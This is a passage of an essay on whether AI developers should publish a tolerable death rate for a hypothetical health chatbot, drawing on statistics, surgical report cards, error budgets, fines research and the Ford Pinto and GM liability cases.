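Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to release a model. For example, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help, even if it has never calculated that figure. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers reveal their risk tolerance only through the safeguards they choose,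 which most outsiders can't interpret.

But accepting a risk is different from accepting a known rate. Suppose that before launch, the health chatbot's developer thinks it equally likely that the chatbot will cause 1, 10 or 100 deaths a year. The average is 37 deaths a year, but launching the chatbot doesn't mean the developer accepts that rate, let alone 100. It may intend to withdraw the chatbot if the number turns out to be 100.

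This objection gets weaker once the chatbot has been running for a while. If the developer learns that it causes about 10 deaths a year and leaves it running unchanged, the developer has accepted about that many. Even before launch, without knowing the true rate, the developer could say how many deaths would make it withdraw the chatbot. And if it doesn't know the rate only because it never tries to count the deaths, that is a poor excuse for not giving a number.

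### Challenging a number

Developers that state no rate still face challenges. Families sue, and journalists report deaths that they connect with chatbots. But these challenges mostly concern particular cases. If a critic says that ten deaths a year are too many, the developer can reply that it takes every death seriously, which may be true but doesn't answer the criticism. If the developer has said that it accepts ten, the critic can point out that refusing the most dangerous questions would prevent five of those deaths and give up only two rescues, and ask why it still answers them.

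xAI's old limits gave critics a number to attack in this way, and its current promise of "acceptable" risk does not.

Another reason to set a limit in advance, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable. Suppose the health chatbot has caused 12 deaths by November. Staff who don't want to lose revenue can persuade themselves that 12 was always a reasonable number, unless the developer announced a limit of 10 in January.

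Developers could still persuade themselves that three of the 12 people would have died anyway, and count only nine. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and ask each one about a single stage in the chain of events. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the total towards a convenient figure.

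They also advise companies to treat these limits as one consideration among several for now, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They were writing mainly about catastrophes such as biological attacks, not about repeated harms that someone could in principle count.

### Three hundred million conversations

Suppose a developer promises no more than one death per 100 million conversations and has found no deaths so far. It needs to know how many conversations it must monitor before finding no deaths is good evidence that it is keeping its promise.

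To be 95% confident that its rate is below one death per 100 million conversations, a developer must monitor about 300 million conversations without finding a death. If each conversation has a probability p of causing a death, the chance that n conversations cause none is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−np) when p is very small. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

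The health chatbot has 300 million conversations in less than four months. But monitoring them means finding out whether each user came to harm afterwards, which the developer usually can't learn from the transcripts. The test is also hard to pass. A chatbot that only just met the promised rate would cause three deaths on average over that many conversations, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. That chance would rise to 22% for a chatbot twice as safe as promised, and to 74% for one ten times as safe.

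Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no more dangerous than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

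A larger fleet could gather the evidence much faster. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concludes that "widespread deployment will be the true test". The public would then bear the risk before anyone knew how large it was.

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven that far. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered more than 220 million miles by March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of the 275 million miles needed.

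Evidence on more common harms arrives sooner. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) found statistically significant reductions of 86% in injury crashes and 94% in crashes that set off an airbag, after only 5.4 million miles. Over that distance, typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of having none, so a perfect record on serious injuries would have been weak evidence that the cars were safer. Waymo also puts 95% confidence intervals on its graphs and leaves out cities where it has driven too few miles. A chatbot's developer could adopt similar practices.

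In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one safety researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's method relies only on how far a car has driven without a failure. Engineers have good evidence about a car before it reaches the road, and safe miles add to their confidence. The objection is fair, but the researcher concedes that strong claims of safety remain hard to prove. Chatbot developers have weaker evidence before release because their tests mostly measure bad answers, not deaths.

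### Ten promised and fourteen counted

Now suppose somebody does count every death the health chatbot causes. The developer has promised an average of no more than 10 a year, and the count for one year is 14. The developer may still have kept its promise, because if the chatbot's true average is exactly 10, chance alone will produce 14 or more deaths in about 13.6% of years.

The table shows what a single year's count would establish at 95% confidence.

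| Deaths counted in the year | What the count shows |
|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | The true average is below 10 |
| 5 to 15 | Neither |
| 16 or more | The true average is above 10 |

If between 5 and 15 people die, whether the developer is judged to have kept its promise depends on who has the burden of proof. Even 15 deaths are too few for critics to show that it broke the promise, and even five are too many for the developer to show that it kept it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers of high-risk AI should carry this burden, as companies do in other dangerous industries, and show that their risks are below limits set by regulators. A developer that publishes a rate without saying who has the burden of proof can respond to any death toll in this range by saying that nobody has shown it broke its promise.

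A single year's count would often miss a serious failure. If the chatbot's true average were 15 deaths a year, 50% more than promised, the count would be below 16 in 57% of years. Over five years, the promise would allow 50 deaths, and a count of 63 or more would be good evidence that the developer had broken it. The same chatbot would reach that count more than 90% of the time. By then, however, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

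Chance matters less for the largest companies. A company with 1.2 billion users and the same rate per user would be promising no more than 600 deaths a year, and chance alone would push deaths above 640 in only about one year in twenty. The companies whose products could kill the most people are therefore the least able to blame a missed target on luck.

These figures assume that each death is independent of the others. If a faulty update gave thousands of users the same bad advice, several might die in the same week, and the yearly count would vary more.

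### Deaths that never come to light

Counting every death is much harder than allowing for chance. If only one death in five comes to light, the health chatbot's 10 deaths look like 2, and its death rate appears to be a fifth of what the developer promised. A chatbot that killed 50 people would appear to have only just kept the promise. By the rule of three, the developer would also need five times as many conversations without a known death, or 1.5 billion, to show that the true rate is below one in 100 million.

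*Missing data as data* illustrates the problem with burglaries. If 99% of a city's people reply to a survey and none report a burglary, burglary is probably rare there. If only 10% reply and none report one, that is much weaker evidence. People who ask a chatbot about their health don't normally report what happened to them afterwards, and those who die can't.

Drug companies have the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under regulatory guidance, companies should not use these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If nobody in the trials had the side effect, they should instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for a drug tested on 3,000 people. The true rate may be far lower, but the company knows how many people it studied.

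Mental health researchers don't always check for harm either. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a 2026 review, examined 37 studies of digital self-help for young people. Three of them implied that nobody was harmed but didn't explain how the researchers had checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study finds no harm, how thorough the search was and how many people it covered for how long. A developer that reported no deaths should have to answer the same questions.

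If the developer knew that it was finding one death in five, it could multiply its count by five, but nobody has an estimate of this kind for chatbots. Road safety researchers do make such corrections. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures miss about a quarter of injuries, and correcting for this raises the American injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles.

A promise about known deaths also gives the developer a reason not to look for more. If its product caused ten deaths and better monitoring let it find six of them instead of two, its count would triple even though its users were no less safe. A rival with as many deaths but weaker monitoring would appear to have the safer product.

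Mandatory reporting reduces this problem for driverless cars. Waymo updates its figures on the same schedule as the crash reports it must file with the federal government, and outside researchers have used the federal reports to make their own comparison.

### Whether the person would have died anyway

Even when a death comes to light, someone has to decide whether the chatbot caused it. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a question from law: "but for the model, would the harm have occurred?" This is fairly easy to answer if a chatbot gives a healthy man a wrong dose and he dies of an overdose that night. It is much harder if a woman who has been suicidal for years talks to a chatbot for a month and then kills herself. The chatbot may have encouraged her, delayed her death or made no difference.

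Comparing totals would not help much. Suppose that 2,000 of the health chatbot's 20 million users would die by suicide in an average year without it. Chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by almost 90, so 10 extra deaths would be undetectable in the total.

The developer could instead ask a panel of psychiatrists to read the conversations and judge each case. The result would depend heavily on the standard they used. Suppose they review 20 suicides and conclude that, in each case, there is a 40% chance the person would have lived without the chatbot. The expected number of deaths caused by the chatbot is then eight. But the panel would report zero if it counted only deaths the chatbot had more likely than not caused, and 20 if it counted every death the chatbot might have caused. If the limit were 10, the developer would meet it under the first standard and exceed it under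 the second.

Choosing the standard before the year began would at least stop a developer from picking whichever one gave the better result. Outsiders would still need to see the conversations to check the result, and these are among the most private conversations people have.

For now, then, outsiders can't reliably check a promise about deaths, though they could check one about bad answers by testing the model.

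### New York's heart surgeons

The claim that scrutiny makes people more careful has long been tested in American heart surgery. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. The state adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, because surgeons who took the hardest cases would otherwise look the worst.

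*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Edward Hannan and colleagues in which the adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The best, middling and worst performers all improved.

But bypass surgery was also getting safer in places that did not publish death rates. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, studied Massachusetts, which had no such programme. Its adjusted death rate was 35% lower in 1992 than in 1990, and 42% lower by 1994. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* summarises another study, in which deaths among older patients after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. Even if publication explains that whole difference, it accounts for less than half of New York's improvement. *The impact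 of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* lists a study in which deaths in Cleveland, where hospitals also published death rates, fell no faster than in the rest of the state.

Some of the benefit may also come from measuring results, whether or not anyone publishes them. *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) found that when Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards, surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their own performance as to profit incentives. Hospitals in northern New England improved by visiting one another and sharing what worked, an approach that *Cardiac surgery report cards comprehensive review and statistical critique* presents as an alternative to publication. A chatbot's developer might likewise take more care because it had started counting deaths. However, surgeons who want to do well by their patients may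 respond to bad results more readily than a company with shareholders.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Surgeons can lower their death rates by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. Adjusting the rates for how sick patients are reduces the temptation to turn them away, but surgeons can see risks that aren't in the official records. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

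*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this hurt patients. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who has a heart attack, so the researchers followed all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994, including those who never had surgery. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

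After the report cards appeared, the patients who had bypass surgery in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, measured by how much hospital care they had needed the year before. Heart attack patients as a group did not become healthier. More of them had bypass surgery, but all the extra operations went to the less ill patients.

Among sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, because the increase was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Dranove and colleagues also found a benefit, which was that teaching hospitals began to treat more of the severely ill, but they concluded that the report cards had left patients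 worse off overall, at least in the short run.

These findings are consistent with the fall in New York's published death rate, because that rate covered only people who had the operation. It can fall while patients whom surgeons turn away get worse.

A chatbot's developer could improve its figures in the same way. Suppose 1 million of the health chatbot's users have heart disease, and they account for 4 of the 10 deaths it causes each year and 20 of the 40 it prevents. If the developer excludes them, its harm rate falls from one death per 2 million users to about one per 3.2 million. But the net number of lives the chatbot saves also falls, from 30 a year to 14, so 16 more people die each year.

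Some health authorities have tried to remove the incentive to turn away high-risk patients by leaving the most dangerous cases out of the published figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons became less cautious after authorities excluded heart attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. If a developer left suicidal users out of its harm rate, it would have less reason to turn them away, but the public would not know how often the people in most danger were harmed. Publishing a separate rate for them would be safer.

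### What video and social platforms publish

Large internet platforms already publish rates similar to those an AI developer could report. YouTube estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, and Meta makes similar estimates for Facebook and Instagram. Both have reviewers check samples of what people saw. These rates are more informative to the public than a count of deleted posts, which can rise because the company is catching more or because people are posting more.

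Like the rate of bad answers from a chatbot, these figures don't show how many people came to harm. The platforms also write the rules that define a violation. If a company narrowed its definition of hate speech, its rate could fall even though users saw the same posts. Platforms also change their rules and software constantly, and there is no equivalent of Massachusetts to compare them with, so it is hard to tell whether publishing the rates made them more careful.

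The evidence from New York's hospitals and the platforms is about publishing what has happened, because neither the hospitals' death rates nor the platforms' figures were stated as acceptable rates. A developer could publish similar figures without saying what rate it would accept. Stating an acceptable rate would let critics show that the developer had broken its own promise, provided they could count the deaths. It could also lead the developer to treat a target as an allowance, or give a jury a reason to punish the company for its candour.

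## The argument that a stated rate becomes a licence to harm

A developer that announces a ceiling of ten deaths a year may find it easier to cause ten. Its staff might stop worrying about deaths below the ceiling, or treat the penalty for exceeding it as a business expense. The public might conclude from the announcement that some deaths don't matter much. The developer might also put more effort into how it counts deaths than into preventing them. These worries rest on different evidence, and a remedy for one may not reduce the others.

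### Spending an error budget

Google's engineers already work with a stated tolerance for failure. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter from the company's book on keeping its services running, explains why they don't aim for perfect reliability. Each improvement can cost a hundred times as much as the last, and people on unreliable phone networks would never notice the difference. Managers therefore set a target, such as answering 99.99% of requests. For a service with 2.5 million requests a day, that allows 250 errors. Google calls these permitted failures an "error budget". While any budget remains, developers may release new features, which always risks breaking something. When the budget runs out, releases stop until the service is more reliable.

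Under this system, leaving much of the budget unused is wasteful. Google wants a service to beat its target, "but not by much", because the extra reliability means fewer new features. It views the target as "both a minimum and a maximum". A team with plenty of budget left can take more risks.

Suppose the health chatbot's developer has a ceiling of 10 deaths a year, and the chatbot has caused four by the end of September. A manager who treats the ceiling as an error budget sees room for six more, so she releases a new model in October without the usual review by doctors. The review would have caught a mistake that kills three people. The year ends with seven deaths, and the developer reports that it stayed well below its ceiling.

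When a web page fails to load, the user can try again and may well benefit from the feature whose release caused the failure, but nobody can compensate a user who has died. Staying below the permitted number of deaths doesn't waste an opportunity, since it means that more people are alive. A release that will kill three people might be justified if it saves more than three, but the number of deaths still permitted that year is irrelevant, because the justification would be the same whether four or nine people had already died.

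Google itself treats some failures as more serious than others. If a contacts app sometimes fails to show profile pictures, engineers fix the problem while the app keeps running, but if it shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down. A death is surely at least as serious as that breach of privacy.

The reply is that a budget can also stop a release. According to the chapter, teams without one usually reach an informal balance between speed and care, which may depend on little more than who negotiates better. Without a ceiling, the chatbot's manager could still have skipped the review, and could have done so after the tenth death as well as the fourth. The chapter also only describes a practice. It shows that people can treat a tolerance as an allowance, but it does not show that they always will, and it does not test whether teams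 with budgets cause more failures than teams without them.

A developer could keep the part of the system that stops releases and drop the part that permits them. For example, it could halt new releases after ten deaths but still require every review if there had been only four. Google acknowledges that even the part that stops releases works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to halt a launch.

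### A fine for late parents

A regulator might try to enforce a ceiling by charging the developer for deaths. The best-known evidence that this could backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and if parents were late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The parents' contracts did not mention any penalty.

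For four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. An hour's babysitting cost more, and a parking fine was 75 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

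| Centres | Weeks 1 to 4, no fine | Weeks 5 to 16, fine | Weeks 17 to 20, fine cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. Parents may have feared some unknown punishment, such as losing their child's place, and then learned that a small fine was the worst that would happen. Or they may have thought of the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

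Either could happen to an AI developer. Suppose a regulator that has never said what it would do about chatbot deaths announces a penalty of $1 million for each one. The developer had feared that the regulator would shut it down, but now knows that ten deaths will cost it $10 million. Safeguard A would cost $20 million, so, as with low court awards, paying for the deaths would be cheaper than preventing them. Staff who once saw each death as a disaster might also start to see it as an expense.

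A higher penalty would work better, and one equal to the value of a statistical life would make safeguard A worth buying. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. But a token payment can be worse than none. In another of their experiments, people offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people offered only a flat fee for taking part.

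The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage quoted by Econlib, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records in the day-care study and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a similar, later study in which the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Late pick-ups rose again during the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before.

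A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town began fining late parents in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected its staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Other changes between the two years may have helped, but parents had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst that could happen.

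A laboratory experiment suggests that people respond to fines in different ways. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance for a task. Anyone who didn't do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Making those who skipped the task compensate the partner had no effect on average, but it made selfish people more likely to do the task and public-spirited people less likely. When the money went to the experimenter instead, so that it looked like a punishment rather than a purchase, public-spirited people became more likely to do the task.

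A company with shareholders may behave more like the selfish participants, in which case a penalty would probably make it more careful, though its engineers may be more like the public-spirited ones. Either way, a stated tolerance doesn't have to come with a fine. If the health chatbot's developer has to withdraw the chatbot's advice on medicines once deaths pass the ceiling, it can't simply pay for an eleventh death and carry on.

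### Admitting that innocent people will suffer

Courts inevitably convict some innocent people, but they don't announce how many wrongful convictions they will accept. Tribe (1971) argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that they are right not to. He was responding to a proposal that jurors use a formula to combine the evidence into a probability of guilt. A juror might arrive at 95% and vote to convict, knowing there was a 1 in 20 chance that the defendant was innocent.

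Tribe thought saying this openly would do harm. The jury would be telling the defendant that it would rather risk convicting him unjustly than demand more proof. Members of the public might conclude that sacrificing innocent people was not very serious, and might feel less safe from wrongful conviction themselves. He saw a vast difference between a system that convicts perhaps one innocent person in a hundred even though every jury tries to avoid mistakes, and one that instructs juries to aim for a 1% error rate.

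The families of people killed by the health chatbot could make a similar complaint. If the developer had announced a ceiling of ten deaths, they would know it had decided in advance to accept losses like theirs.

Tribe's argument is weaker against a ceiling than against a juror's 95%, however, because a ceiling does not concern any particular person. He discussed a closer parallel, in which lawmakers design trials to convict 800 of every thousand guilty defendants and 12 of every thousand innocent ones. He thought a community that made this choice would struggle to keep saying that it never deliberately sacrifices the innocent. But he considered this less serious than a jury knowingly risking the conviction of an innocent person in front of it. A developer would be in the jury's position if its staff saw that a user was in danger and did nothing because the year's total was still low.

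Tribe wrote that if courts really did convict people despite a measured doubt, being candid about it "might have great value". He objected to a number because jurors try to be certain, and a number would misrepresent what they do. The health chatbot's developer, by contrast, knows that its product kills about ten people a year and keeps it running, so a number would describe its decision accurately.

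### Why societies hide these choices

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examine how societies decide who gets scarce goods such as kidney dialysis and who suffers without them. According to a 1978 review in *Kirkus Reviews*, they find faults in markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom as ways of choosing. Each method offends some value that people care about, so societies adopt one, grow unhappy with it and change to another.

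Bobbitt explained in Time during the coronavirus pandemic that societies also disguise these choices when making them openly would mean putting a price on something "priceless". Injury lawsuits are one disguise. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Calabresi writes that injury law does price lives to some extent, but avoids the "heavy moral costs" of doing so "obviously and directly". A chatbot company that quietly settles with each victim's family likewise puts a price on deaths without having to defend a total.

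Bobbitt mentions two hospitals, in New Jersey and New York, that withdrew their pandemic rules for rationing care after the rules became public. One reason for a government not to write such rules, according to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that officially ranking one group of patients below another would set a precedent for later shortages. But the article also points out that if ventilators had run out, hospital staff would have had to choose who got one, under great stress and without a mandate. When an AI developer avoids the subject of acceptable deaths, the choice similarly falls to the engineers who decide how readily its chatbot refuses questions.

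Bobbitt himself wants explicit rules. He argues that honesty matters as much as the other values at stake, and that records of who received care would eventually reveal how hospitals had chosen. AI companies' internal estimates of deaths could likewise come out in a lawsuit.

### The publicity principle

Immanuel Kant gave a more basic argument against secrecy in 1795. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he meant this as a test for politics, and that it can plausibly be read as a necessary condition only, so that a policy could pass and still be wrong. John Rawls similarly thought that principles of justice must be ones that all citizens can know and accept together. Bernard Williams criticized what he called "Government House utilitarianism", in which an elite,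 like colonial officials, runs society by a moral theory that it hides from everyone else.

The health chatbot's developer could be tempted to keep its death rate secret. Suppose publishing the rate would frighten away a fifth of its users. The chatbot would then cause 8 deaths a year instead of 10, but prevent only 32 instead of 40, so six more people would die each year. A developer that cared only about the number of lives saved would therefore not publish the rate. Williams's criticism applies even if the developer has calculated correctly, because it would be hiding a risk to users' lives from them in order to manage their behaviour.

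But the publicity principle doesn't require a ceiling. A developer could satisfy it by publishing the measured death rate, its policy on refusing questions and its reasons for that policy. The principle is a good argument against hiding the deaths, but it does little to answer Tribe's objection to declaring a level of error acceptable. Experiments with jurors offer some evidence on whether people would take such a declaration as callous.

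### Choosing what to count

A developer can also meet its ceiling by changing what it measures. Google's chapter shows how much freedom even honest developers have to do this. Advertisers used one Google service mostly during business hours, so engineers scheduled regular outages for maintenance and counted them separately from unplanned failures. For most services, Google measures the share of requests that succeed rather than the share of time the service is running, because some part of a worldwide system is nearly always running. A team struggling to release new features may also loosen its target.

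All of these choices can be sensible, as can each choice in the table, which starts with the health chatbot's ten deaths and adds a restriction in each row. The figures after the first row are invented.

| What the developer counts | Deaths | Conversations | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths caused by health advice | 10 | 1 billion | 1 per 100 million |
| Only those where reviewers are confident of the cause | 6 | 1 billion | 1 per 167 million |
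| Only those within a day of the conversation | 4 | 1 billion | 1 per 250 million |
| The same deaths, divided by conversations on all subjects | 4 | 10 billion | 1 per 2.5 billion |

The developer could defend each step by saying that it shouldn't take the blame for doubtful cases, that deaths weeks later often have other causes, and that it sells one chatbot for all purposes. Yet together these steps improve the reported rate 25-fold without making anybody safer. A developer that promised no more than one death per billion conversations could claim to have kept its promise comfortably while its health advice killed people at ten times the promised rate.

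A developer can also simply abandon an inconvenient limit, as xAI did with both of its own.

Manipulation is a problem for every published rate, including one that the developer doesn't call acceptable. Publishing nothing would leave outsiders with even less to check. A developer would do better to settle its definitions before the year begins and publish every row of a table like this one, so that readers can see how much the rate depends on each choice. If it has a good reason to change its measure, it can report both the old and the new one for a few years. Google also leaves the measuring to a monitoring system that neither of the competing teams controls.

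### A ceiling that falls every year

A fixed ceiling of ten deaths a year would let a developer cause seven every year and never improve. Most of the concern that the ceiling becomes an allowance could be addressed by lowering it by a fifth each year and also requiring the developer to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Seven deaths would then exceed the ceiling in the third year, when it reached 6.4. Even in the first year, the developer would have failed if it could have prevented any of the seven at a reasonable cost. The October release that skipped the doctors' review would break the rules however few people had died by then.

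A falling ceiling does less to stop a developer from paying to exceed it. If the developer could pay $1 million for each death above the ceiling, lowering the ceiling would only increase what it owed. The regulator would need a penalty that the developer could not treat as a fee, such as barring it from giving health advice, much as Asnières could exclude a child.

Tribe's objection applies to any ceiling above zero, even a falling one. But a developer with a falling ceiling can truthfully say that it tolerates eight deaths for now and must keep trying to prevent them. Sweden similarly set interim targets for road deaths without calling any death acceptable. Under ALARP, the developer is also more like a jury that tries to avoid every mistake than one told to aim for a 1% error rate.

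A falling ceiling makes it more tempting to manipulate the count. Once a developer has adopted the least expensive safeguards, reclassifying a death may be easier than preventing one. A developer could also appear to have met the second year's ceiling by chance, without improving, because a chatbot that still caused ten deaths a year on average would record eight or fewer in about a third of years. And if a regulator based each new ceiling on the previous year's deaths, the developer would have a reason not to reduce deaths too far. Announcing the whole schedule at the start would remove that incentive.

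A falling ceiling could also cause deaths. It would reach about five deaths after three years and about two after seven. The developer could get down to five by refusing the most dangerous questions, which would save lives overall. If it then had no safeguard left except refusing more questions, each further cut would prevent more rescues than deaths. The schedule would therefore need an exception for such cuts. Someone other than the developer would have to decide when the exception applied, because an estimate of lives saved is at least as easy to distort as a count of deaths.

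## How juries and the public judge companies that put a number on deaths

A developer that publishes a ceiling of ten deaths a year may later have to defend it to a jury that has just heard from a victim's family. The closest evidence on how jurors would react comes from American carmakers, whose staff in the 1970s put a dollar value on deaths, and from experiments in which people acted as jurors in similar cases.

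### Ford's analysis and the Pinto

In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the lower amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

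In a 1973 analysis, Ford's staff put a price on deaths from fires after rollovers, in response to a safety rule that the federal government was considering. According to Viscusi, the analysis put the cost of preventing the fires at $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million, and the benefits at $49.6 million, counting each death as $200,000. Many people believe Ford had calculated that it would be cheaper to pay the victims of Pinto fires than to prevent the fires. But the analysis did not concern rear-end crashes, and at $11 each, $137.5 million would pay for changes to 12.5 million vehicles, about four times the number of Pintos Ford ever built.

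Ford's analysis covered American vehicles in general and did not consider what the company might owe in lawsuits, according to WardsAuto, which draws on research by the law professor Gary Schwartz. Even the psychologist Robert MacCoun repeated the popular version of the Pinto story in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, writing that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each car that could have prevented almost 200 deaths.

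The sources disagree about the $200,000 value Ford put on a life. Viscusi says Ford based it on typical court awards, while WardsAuto says Ford put a value on life because federal regulators did so. The figure was far below the value of a statistical life (VSL).

The appeal judges had other reasons to condemn Ford. In the company's own crash tests, the Pinto's fuel tank had leaked at 21 miles per hour, and senior managers knew the results. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The judges cited a 1971 report on how much Ford would save by postponing such changes as evidence that it had weighed costs. They concluded that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", though the rules of appeal required them to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Grimshaw. The jury may therefore have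 punished Ford mainly for selling a car the company knew was dangerous, and might have done so even if nobody there had put a price on a death.

*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's calculation that the Pinto's total death rate in 1975 was 8.7% below the average for cars of its size. But its death rate in rear-end crashes with fire was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars, although Schwartz warned against reading much into this comparison. The Pinto's good overall record was little help to Ford in a trial about the one kind of crash in which the car may have been worse. The health chatbot's developer could face the same difficulty if it told a jury that its product saved 30 more people a year than it killed.

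### $2.20 a car

An engineer named Edward Ivey did a similar calculation for General Motors (GM) in 1973. He also valued each death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that it was "really impossible to put a value on human life".

His memo later hurt GM in a lawsuit over a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu that caught fire when a speeding drunk driver hit it from behind. Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend were in the car, and all six suffered severe burns. Their lawyers said that GM could have prevented the fire by moving the fuel tank further from the bumper, for $8.59 a car. In 1999 a jury awarded the victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror said of GM, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." *Polishing up the Pinto* says a later ruling reduced the punitive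 damages to around $1 billion.

Viscusi thinks GM's real mistake was to use too small a number. Ivey's result is what one gets from 55 deaths among 5 million new cars a year:

55 × $200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $2.20 per car.

Viscusi replaces the $200,000 with $7 million, a typical VSL at the time of the trial:

55 × $7,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $77 per car.

The change is then worth about nine times its cost, so a company that did this calculation properly would have moved the tank. The change would have been worthwhile even if it prevented only one in eight of the deaths. If it prevented all of them, any value above about $780,000 per life would have justified it, so the exact VSL hardly matters.

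But a better calculation would not have satisfied every juror. One complained that there was no evidence the car was as safe as GM could have made it. By that standard, a company is at fault whenever it leaves out a safety feature, however expensive.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether people would be more lenient towards a company that did the calculation properly. The 489 participants, all eligible for jury service, read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The new system would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families compensation, and the company had since changed its design. Participants read standard jury instructions, then said whether they would award punitive damages and how much.

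Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. A second experiment with 206 people added the last two accounts in the table.

| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, the government's VSL | No lower | $10 million |
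| Had an analysis but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Had an analysis and explained why such analyses are useful | 76% | $1 million |

The company in the third row did what economists recommend. It used the same VSL as the federal car safety regulator and turned down a change that would have cost more than that per life saved. Yet the median award against it was ten times the median award against a company that had done no analysis.

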